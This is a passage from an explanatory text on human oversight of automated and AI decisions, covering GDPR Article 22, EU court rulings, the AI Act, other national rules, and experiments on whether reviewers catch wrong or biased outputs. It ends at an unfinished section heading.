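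Engineers describe some of these arrangements by the person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. In the imaginary welfare office with 10,000 claimants, a threshold of 70 flags 650 people, 490 of them honest. With a person in the loop, a caseworker must open a flagged claimant's file and agree to the suspension before it takes effect. With a person on the loop, the software suspends payments by itself while a supervisor watches and can step in. People over the loop, such as managers, auditors or councillors, decide whether the office should use the software at all, where to set the threshold, and whether a flag should lead to a suspension or only to a letter asking for payslips.

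Terms for human oversight vary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework uses "over the loop" when a supervisor can take control while the system is running, but many other writers would call this "on the loop."

Caseworkers, supervisors and councillors catch different mistakes. A caseworker may find that the 9,000 euros in a claimant's account belong to her neighbour's widow. A supervisor won't, because she sees mostly totals. But if a faulty update raises the number of suspensions from 650 to 1,500 overnight, the supervisor can notice and stop the software, while ten caseworkers might each notice only a longer queue. Councillors who raise the threshold to 90 spare 392 honest claimants with one vote, but the software still flags another 98.

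### Utah's prescribing pilot

An agency can also change the form of oversight as it learns more about a system. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

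The physician can prevent a wrong prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, she can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has used the cream for several days. By the third stage, no one reviews most patients' prescriptions, and the sample is useful mainly for estimating how often the AI makes mistakes.

The early stages can miss many errors. If the physician finds no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, since an AI with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A dangerous error that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not occur among the first 500.

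This may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and its mistakes should be fairly mild. The same timetable would be harder to defend for suspending benefits. Having reviewed a fixed number of cases is also a poor reason on its own to loosen oversight. If the reviewer had to correct 20 of the first 100 decisions, the system isn't ready for the next stage.

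### Green's survey of 41 policies

Most official rules are simpler than Utah's. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 documents and sorts them by their main requirement. The documents include papers about two kinds of controversial American risk tool, criminal justice scores such as COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-protection score.

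| Central demand | All documents | Laws and bills | Official guidance | Papers on risk tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Legislators overwhelmingly chose to restrict fully automated decisions. Some countries, including Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa, prohibit them by default. Others, such as Brazil and Uganda, permit them but protect the people affected. Twelve of the laws and bills explicitly let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green points out that restrictions on fully automated decisions don't affect many of the systems that cause public anger, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision.

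The documents that stress discretion mostly come from organisations with a tool to defend. Northpointe encouraged staff to override COMPAS where their professional judgement differed. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted COMPAS scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would use their discretion with each defendant. The third group of documents contains demands for "meaningful" involvement, because a person can have discretion and hardly use it. But in 2022 these demands appeared mainly in guidance, which is easier to ignore than a statute.

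The table can't show how common each approach is around the world, because Green found the documents through news stories, academic literature and searches for recent laws, and about a quarter of them concern tools chosen because they were controversial. Green also doubts that any of the three approaches works.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Many of the laws in the first group follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Suspending a benefit, for example, has legal effects. The regulation's own example of a significant decision is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

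Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Even under an exception, it may use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

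A benefit claimant has no contract with the welfare office, and her consent would hardly be free if her rent depended on giving it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the office therefore needs a law that authorises the automation and includes suitable safeguards. Article 22 doesn't specify those safeguards, although it does for automation based on a contract or consent, so the claimant's protection depends largely on her country's parliament. Germany, for example, allows fully automated administrative decisions only where a statute permits them and the authority has no discretion. An agency there could automate the calculation of a benefit more easily than a decision about whether a family deserves an exception.

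### When a score is the decision

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if any human signature were enough to exempt a decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will pay their debts. A woman who had failed to get a loan after a poor SCHUFA report asked the company about her data. It told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

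The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, since it hadn't decided anything. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so organisations must respect it even if nobody invokes the right.

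The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the score suggests. But the Court didn't specify how often decisions must follow the score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that follows the score in 98 of 100 cases is surely covered, while one that follows it in 70 could dispute that it is. The case also concerned a score that one company calculated and another used. A welfare office that calculates its own fraud scores can explain them, so the gap in protection that worried the judges doesn't arise, and a court would more likely ask whether the office's caseworkers played a real part in the decisions.

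### What a company must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court ruled on what explanations people can demand under this article. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's finances as too weak.

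According to the Court, the company must explain, concisely and in easily understood terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

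The office might explain to the claimant who was looking after the funeral money that the software would not have flagged her without a sudden 9,000 euros in deposits. She would know at once what to tell the office. Such an explanation is less useful if a flag results from many small factors, because the office could truthfully name a dozen differences in her record that would have cleared her, and might choose to mention her missing payslip rather than her three changes of address.

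### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the amendment would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

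The change to the contract exception is probably the more important one. Organisations could still automate a significant decision only under one of three exceptions. Today, a bank that employs loan officers would find it hard to argue that it needs software alone to decide on loans. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter that an officer could make the decision. The draft explanation in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) says that a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, a comparison that leaves out decisions made by loan officers.

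The EU's data protection authorities replied in a joint opinion in February 2026 that the prohibition in principle should stay. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also moved towards keeping it. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the change to Article 22. In April the Council's presidency explained that its next draft preserved the prohibition with limited exemptions (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). However, that draft kept the looser reading of the contract exception in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that courts use to interpret a law. Another draft in May (Council of the EU, 2026) also kept the right to human intervention for people affected by contract-based decisions.

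On 21 October, the member states agreed on their negotiating position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament has many proposed amendments to consider. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 on data protection and privacy. So Article 22 still has its original wording in December 2026.

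The same package could affect how people find out that software made a decision about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse a request if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might have used this against a driver who wanted evidence about her dismissal. The Council's drafts instead let companies refuse a request only if they can demonstrate abusive intent, or if the request is plainly unfounded or excessive for other reasons, such as repetition.

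### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems rather than decisions, so it also covers software that only advises a person. The uses it treats as high-risk include deciding who gets or loses essential public benefits, assessing whether people are creditworthy, and screening job applicants.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, developers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking.

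Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a system on the list makes or helps make decisions about them.

Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. A welfare office might comply by having a trained supervisor on the loop, if that is adequate for the risk. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a watch list, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

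The Act is also not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have applied to a European Robodebt. The people who received the demands could still have relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, because the GDPR covers automated processing of personal data whether or not it involves AI.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

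One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that would help developers comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Because of the delay, the AI Act won't require a welfare office to give anyone the authority to overrule its fraud software until December 2027. Until then, claimants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

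### Britain, Canada and Washington State

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now leave significant decisions to software on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. But they must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

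The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. A decision that someone approves without considering it is clearly automated under this definition, but automated decisions are now lawful in more cases than before.

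In more cases, British claimants will therefore get a human review only if they ask for one. If they ask as rarely as the American patients who appealed fewer than one in eight insurance refusals, most wrong decisions will stand.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal agencies and covers systems that support officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, an agency fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects may be. At the two lower levels, software may decide alone. At the two upper levels, the 2021 wording that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" and a human to make the final decision.

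This resembles UNESCO's demand for a human decision where the effects are hard to reverse, but it includes a procedure for identifying such cases. The weakness is that the agency answers the questionnaire itself. An optimistic answer about reversibility could move a system from the third level to the second and save the agency the cost of a human decision. Agencies have to publish the results, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

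The US state of Washington passed a law on government use of facial recognition in 2020. Agencies that use the technology for decisions with significant effects, such as those on housing, jobs or criminal justice, must ensure that the decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". The statute defines this as review or oversight by trained people with the authority to alter the decision. Their training must cover what the technology can and can't do. The law also provides for oversight before use by requiring an agency to publish an accountability report, invite comments and hold at least three community meetings.

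| Rules | When a person must be available | What the person can do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or on request afterwards under the contract and consent exceptions | Change the decision | In force, amendment under negotiation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use | Disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system | Applies to listed uses from December 2027 |
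| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | On request after the decision | Reconsider the decision | In force |
| Canada's directive | Before the decision, at the two upper levels | Make the final decision | In force for federal agencies |
| Washington's facial recognition law | Not specified | Alter the decision | In force |

### What "meaningful" requires

None of these laws fully defines meaningful involvement. Green finds three elements in the documents that call for it. The reviewer needs the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, she has to understand how it works, and she must not depend on it but should weigh its recommendation together with all other relevant information. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

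In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and co-authors (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs enough power to intervene in the system or its effects. She needs access to the relevant knowledge, including how the system works, what the situation is and what will happen if she intervenes. She needs self-control, because someone who is exhausted or frightened may know what to do and still not do it. And her intentions must fit the role, so that she is trying to reduce the risks and not just get through her cases.

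Laws on human oversight mostly cover the overseer's power and knowledge. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires overseers to have authority, competence and training. Laws cover self-control and intentions less often, perhaps because a parliament can't order an official to stay alert or to care. But an agency influences both when it sets working hours, targets and the consequences of disagreeing with the software.

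Good intentions, as a condition for effective oversight, may not require good motives. A clerk who cares only about money would still review files carefully if the office paid her a bonus for every wrong flag she found. Sterz and co-authors could argue that she meets the condition because she intends to find wrong flags, as the role requires. That seems right, and it makes the condition easier to apply, since managers can design incentives more easily than they can judge character. A harder problem is that all four conditions are matters of degree, and the theory doesn't specify how much knowledge or power is enough.

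### A clerk with two minutes per file

Suppose the imaginary welfare office puts one clerk in the loop, so that she must approve each of the 650 suspensions before it takes effect. She has two minutes per file, so the work takes her about 22 hours. With 45 minutes per file, enough to read the bank statements and telephone the claimant, it would take her 13 weeks.

The reviewer's screen has one button to suspend a payment and another to release it. Releasing a payment requires a written justification and her manager's signature, which takes ten minutes, while suspending one requires neither. She has the formal authority to release payments, but each time she does, she falls five files behind.

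In two minutes she can read the score, the main reasons for it and the account balance. She might notice an obvious mistake, such as a birth date that makes the claimant 140 years old. She won't have time to check forty small deposits from the neighbours, and she can't ask whose money it is. Nobody has told her that three in four flags are wrong, so she assumes a score above 70 means the claimant is probably cheating, and reads the file with that in mind.

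At 30 files an hour, she sees more than 200 on a full day, and she is unlikely to read the last one as carefully as the first. She may have excellent intentions, but the office judges her by how many files she closes. More time would give her better knowledge and perhaps make her less tired, but it wouldn't remove the manager's signature or change the target.

Two minutes is sometimes enough for a reviewer to catch a mistake. A Robodebt file might have shown the same income in every fortnight of the year beside a record that the recipient started a full-time course in July. A clerk who knew about averaging could have spotted the mismatch in seconds. The time a reviewer needs depends on the kind of mistake and on whether the evidence is in the file.

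Whether the clerk satisfies the law depends on which law applies. She makes the final decision, so she meets that part of Canada's rule for high-impact systems. If she has had the training, she would also fit Washington's definition of a reviewer, which doesn't mention time. Under the European guidance, her review looks like a token gesture, so the suspensions would count as solely automated and the office would need a law that authorises them. In Britain they would probably count as solely automated too, but the office could continue if it had a lawful ground for using the data and gave claimants the required safeguards. A European court applying Article 26 would have to decide whether someone with two minutes has the "necessary support".

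The office can prove what the clerk does more easily than the claimant can, and under the GDPR it is responsible for showing that it complies. It could start with the time she spends on each file and how often she overrides the software. An override rate means little by itself, because even a careful reviewer would rarely override excellent software. But here, a reviewer who made no mistakes would release 490 of the 650 claimants. If the clerk releases 30, she is either missing most of the errors or noticing them and letting them through.

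This suggests that a person is meaningfully involved in a decision if, before it takes effect, she could change it and would do so given good reason. Most of the legal tests concern whether she could. Whether she would is harder to write into a statute, but an office can measure it by adding 20 files with known wrong flags to the clerk's queue. If she releases 18 of those claimants, two minutes may be enough to catch that kind of mistake. If she releases only two, the office is still suspending nearly everyone the software flags, even with her review.

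## Whether human reviewers notice wrong and biased outputs

Suppose the welfare office gives its clerk 45 minutes per file and stops asking for the manager's signature. She can now overrule the software freely, but she still has to notice when it is wrong. Premise 3 of the argument for oversight depends on this vigilance, the ability to tell a bad output from a good one. Green concluded from the research available in 2022 that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight tasks that official policies give them. Controlled experiments, in which researchers decide who sees which output, show in more detail where reviewers fail.

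### One file, three mistakes

A claimant's tax records show a job at a bakery that she didn't declare. Her file also contains a letter from the bakery showing that she left a month before her benefit began, so anyone who reads it can see that she is honest.

Reviewers with automation bias follow a system's output without checking it enough. For example, a reviewer might see that the software has flagged a claimant and suspend her payments without reading her letter. Psychologists described this problem long before modern AI, for instance in aviation. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that it is hard to combat because technical, psychological, social and normative factors can all contribute.

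Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a system's output even when following it would give better results. If better software takes the letter into account and clears the claimant, a reviewer who distrusts computers might still suspend her because he finds the missing job suspicious.

Selective adherence means following a system's output mainly when it agrees with one's own beliefs or prejudices. For example, a reviewer who thinks that immigrants cheat may immediately suspend a claimant flagged by the software if her name is Fatima. If her name is Anna, the same reviewer may look for an innocent explanation and find the letter that provides it.

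Fatima's payments stop whether her reviewer is careless with every file or only with immigrants' files. To find out which, the office would have to compare many decisions about similar claimants. The difference matters because selective adherence can make treatment less equal even while it reduces mistakes. In the version of the office where 255 of the 490 wrongly flagged people are immigrants, suppose a reviewer clears only 30% of those immigrants but 60% of the others. Wrong suspensions fall from 490 to about 273, but the immigrants' share of them rises from 52% to about 66%.

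### When review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer can also introduce errors. If software makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong ones leaves 300 errors. If she also overturns 5% of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 475 new errors. The total rises from 500 to 775, even though she left 95% of the correct decisions unchanged.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

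c × e > o × (1 − e)

A reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces only if c ÷ o is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e, where e is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors that she corrects, and o is the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. If the error rate is 5%, she must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one.

| Software's error rate | Ratio of c to o needed to break even | Correct decisions a reviewer may overturn if she corrects 40% of errors |
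|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

Better software is harder for a reviewer to improve on. GPT-5 made no errors in Posner and Saran's legal experiment, so a judge who overruled it could only have made the results worse, at least by the researchers' definition of a correct answer.

The same reviewer does much better if she reviews only the 650 claimants whom the software flags at the threshold of 70, because 490 of those flags are wrong. If she corrects 40% of the wrong flags and releases 5% of the fraudsters, the number of errors among them falls from 490 to 302. Even tossing a coin for each file would reduce it to about 325. Both methods do worse than releasing everybody, which would leave only 160 errors.

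The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but some may be more harmful than others. If the 200 errors that the first reviewer corrects are suspensions that could lead to evictions, and the 475 she adds are small overpayments, her review may be worthwhile. It reduces total harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the ones she adds.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, similarly defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness (EDPS, 2025). To apply this standard, an agency has to know how many of its reviewers' overrides were right.

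### Bankers and recruiters with a biased assistant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals prevent discrimination when they make the final decision. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in a report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, and in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

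The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each person had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. They also each received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used these results to train software to predict who would be good at sums and who would repay the most. The "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

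In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals made the decisions. Those in human resources chose whom to hire for the sums, and those in banking chose whom to lend to. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic one. They paid each professional according to how well one of the applicants that professional had chosen performed.

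The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, warning users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and telling users of the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. The screen showed an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, so a participant with the generic AI could see two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female".

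The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed both AIs equally often and afterwards rated them equally fair and accurate. They didn't follow either AI very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades completely.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
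|---|---|---|---|
| Average repayment from applicants that bankers chose | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Average repayment if bankers had followed the AI | – | 115 | 120 |
| Sums solved by applicants that recruiters chose | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums solved if recruiters had followed the AI | – | 61 | 65 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points and solved 61 sums, so the professionals, with or without an AI, did no better than if they had chosen at random. The table may overstate the software's performance, because the researchers tested it only on the 528 people they had trained it on.

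Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The preference for women came from the recruiters, since the bankers showed no significant bias by gender or nationality. The gender bias disappeared when professionals used the fair AI, but they were biased against women and Italians when they used the generic AI, which gave men and Germans better grades.

When Gaudeul and colleagues separated the effect of each grade, the nationality grades clearly moved choices towards Germans, but the gender grades had only a marginal influence. With the generic AI, male participants shifted further against women than female participants did. Italian participants, who had not discriminated by nationality when they decided alone, also shifted further against Italian applicants than German participants did.

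German participants still preferred German applicants when they used the fair AI, which ignored nationality. Removing bias from the software may therefore not prevent discrimination, because the person who makes the final decision can reintroduce the bias.

In their conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That fits the 55% figure and the money the professionals gave up. They also write that participants overrode the fair AI to favour people they preferred, and followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences, which would be selective adherence. But the preferences for applicants that participants had stated before the experiment influenced their choices about as strongly without an AI as with one. So the AIs neither amplified prejudice, as some researchers had feared, nor suppressed it.

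EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's announcement of the results, reports that professionals followed both AIs equally but does not mention that they followed neither very much. A manager reading it might conclude that staff trust computers too readily and tell them to be more sceptical. Greater scepticism towards the fair AI would probably have made the decisions more biased.

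Unlike real reviewers, participants in the experiment saw only six facts about each applicant and couldn't look for other evidence, such as a letter from the bakery. The experiment therefore measured how they weighed the AI's advice against their own preferences, not whether they would have noticed evidence against that advice.

### Online recruiters who copied the AI

An American experiment produced nearly the opposite behaviour. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people on the website Prolific to screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth candidate was unqualified, partly to disguise what the experiment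 was about.

Participants had no AI in the first round. In the later rounds, which came in random order, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers took the moderate level of bias from tests of real language models. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

Because the fifth candidate was unsuitable, a sensible participant had to choose either two White candidates and one other, or the reverse. The researchers measured how often people chose the White majority. These are their estimates for high-status jobs:

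| Recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People chose a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People therefore reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias a little. Despite the 90% figure, every one of these shortlists included at least one Black, Hispanic or Asian candidate. If 90% of the shortlists had two White candidates and 10% had one, 63% of all the people chosen were White, compared with 67% if people had always followed the AI.

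Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates, these participants were 44.6% less likely to choose a White majority for high-status jobs than when there was no AI. Neither experience of hiring nor knowledge about AI in recruitment made a detectable difference.

The participants can't fairly be blamed for all of this, because each saw only one round with the moderately biased AI, and nobody can detect a tendency from a single recommendation. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker one, and participants may have used its recommendation as a tie-breaker. The bias is visible only in the totals, which a recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time doesn't see.

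This may also explain much of the contrast with Europe. The European professionals had money at stake, often had firm preferences, and chose between applicants who differed in age, income and education. The Americans had four similar résumés, little time and no reason to disagree. The experiments also used different measures, so 55% and 90% aren't directly comparable. Still, in both experiments a biased AI changed who was chosen, and the people making the final decision did not prevent it.

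### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence can also occur when advice comes from a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whom Gaudeul and colleagues cite, gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

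In a second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. When they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

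Comparing software with human experts can miss overreliance on software, because someone who accepts advice too readily from both would show no automation bias in this design. But the comparison is useful to a government deciding whether to replace expert reports with a score. If officials apply the same prejudice to both, they will still apply it after the software is removed.

Officials may also follow advice selectively for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Selten and co-authors, who found that street-level officials trust AI recommendations if these confirm their professional judgement. Such a reviewer will seldom learn from the software and will catch its mistakes only where she would have decided correctly without it.

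### A hundred experiments on people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most case-level oversight.

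The differences are measured in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large gain, and 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone, a small loss. For tasks that required choosing between fixed options, the loss was 0.27.

Supporters and opponents of human review can both cite this study. If the law requires a caseworker to make the final decision, giving her an AI will probably help her. But if the agency could legally let the software decide, adding a caseworker may make the decisions less accurate.

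The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and co-authors, who used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
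| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. With the hotel reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and that people who are bad at it can't tell which of the AI's answers to change. An agency that buys software because it is more accurate than the staff should therefore expect the staff to be poor at correcting it.

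Results varied widely between the experiments, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular office. Many of the participants were students or online workers who had no stake in the outcome and couldn't call a claimant. The researchers also measured the quality of the work, such as its accuracy, which isn't the same as fairness. The experiments ended in mid-2023, before the release of the models that now do best on legal files. If software has improved faster than reviewers have, more offices will resemble the hotel experiment than the bird experiment.

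Results in medicine are more encouraging. Researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models for more than 2,100 realistic patient descriptions, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups that included both were significantly more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors.

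Suppose two doctors and an AI are each right 80% of the time, and the majority decides between two possible diagnoses. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three fail on the same patients, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as any one of them alone.

### Do explanations help?

The most popular remedy is to tell the reviewer why the software reached its result. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor the AI's confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The European professionals saw an explanation of every recommendation, but this didn't lead them to reject the discriminatory AI more often. The experiment shows that explanations aren't enough, but not whether they help at all, because every group that used an AI received them.

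Explanations may help reviewers only if they can learn when to believe them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. People working with AI tended to do better than either people or the AI alone when they received both explanations and feedback on the correct answers, but tended to do worse when they received explanations without feedback. For example, if the software lists three changes of address as the reason for a flag, a clerk can't tell whether that is a good reason until she has seen how similar cases turned out.

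This evidence is tentative because the studies with feedback also differed from the others in many other ways. Researchers would need to vary feedback within one experiment to isolate its effect. Feedback is also hard to provide in a benefits office. A clerk who releases a claimant never finds out whether she was right unless someone investigates. To give her feedback, the office could fully investigate a random sample of both the people she suspends and the people she releases. In interviews after the European experiment, participants complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's.

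### Warnings and training

The AI Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty falls on the developer, although many of the causes lie with the organisation that uses the system. A developer can add an on-screen warning but can't reduce a clerk's caseload. The Act also names no other psychological bias, though overseers probably have several. The rule will be hard to enforce too, because a court couldn't prove that someone relied too much on a system without knowing what the right decision was.

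The European experiment is another reason for doubt. Telling professionals clearly that the software might lead them to discriminate did not make them follow it less. If anything, they needed to be warned against their own preferences, and the Act doesn't require such a warning.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether taking an implicit association test affected bias in résumé screening. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, such as a racial group and high status. Companies use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Some participants took the test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias dropped by 13% when participants took the test first.

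The paper supports a weaker claim. People who took the test first chose up to 13% more candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. For high-status jobs, for example, they more often chose mostly Black or Hispanic candidates. The order of the tasks significantly changed the overall pattern across high- and low-status jobs, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant. Participants also took the test only minutes before they chose, so the result is little evidence of how a recruiter would choose months after a training course. The test takes five minutes, which may be reason enough for employers to try it and measure the effect.

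### Deciding before seeing the output

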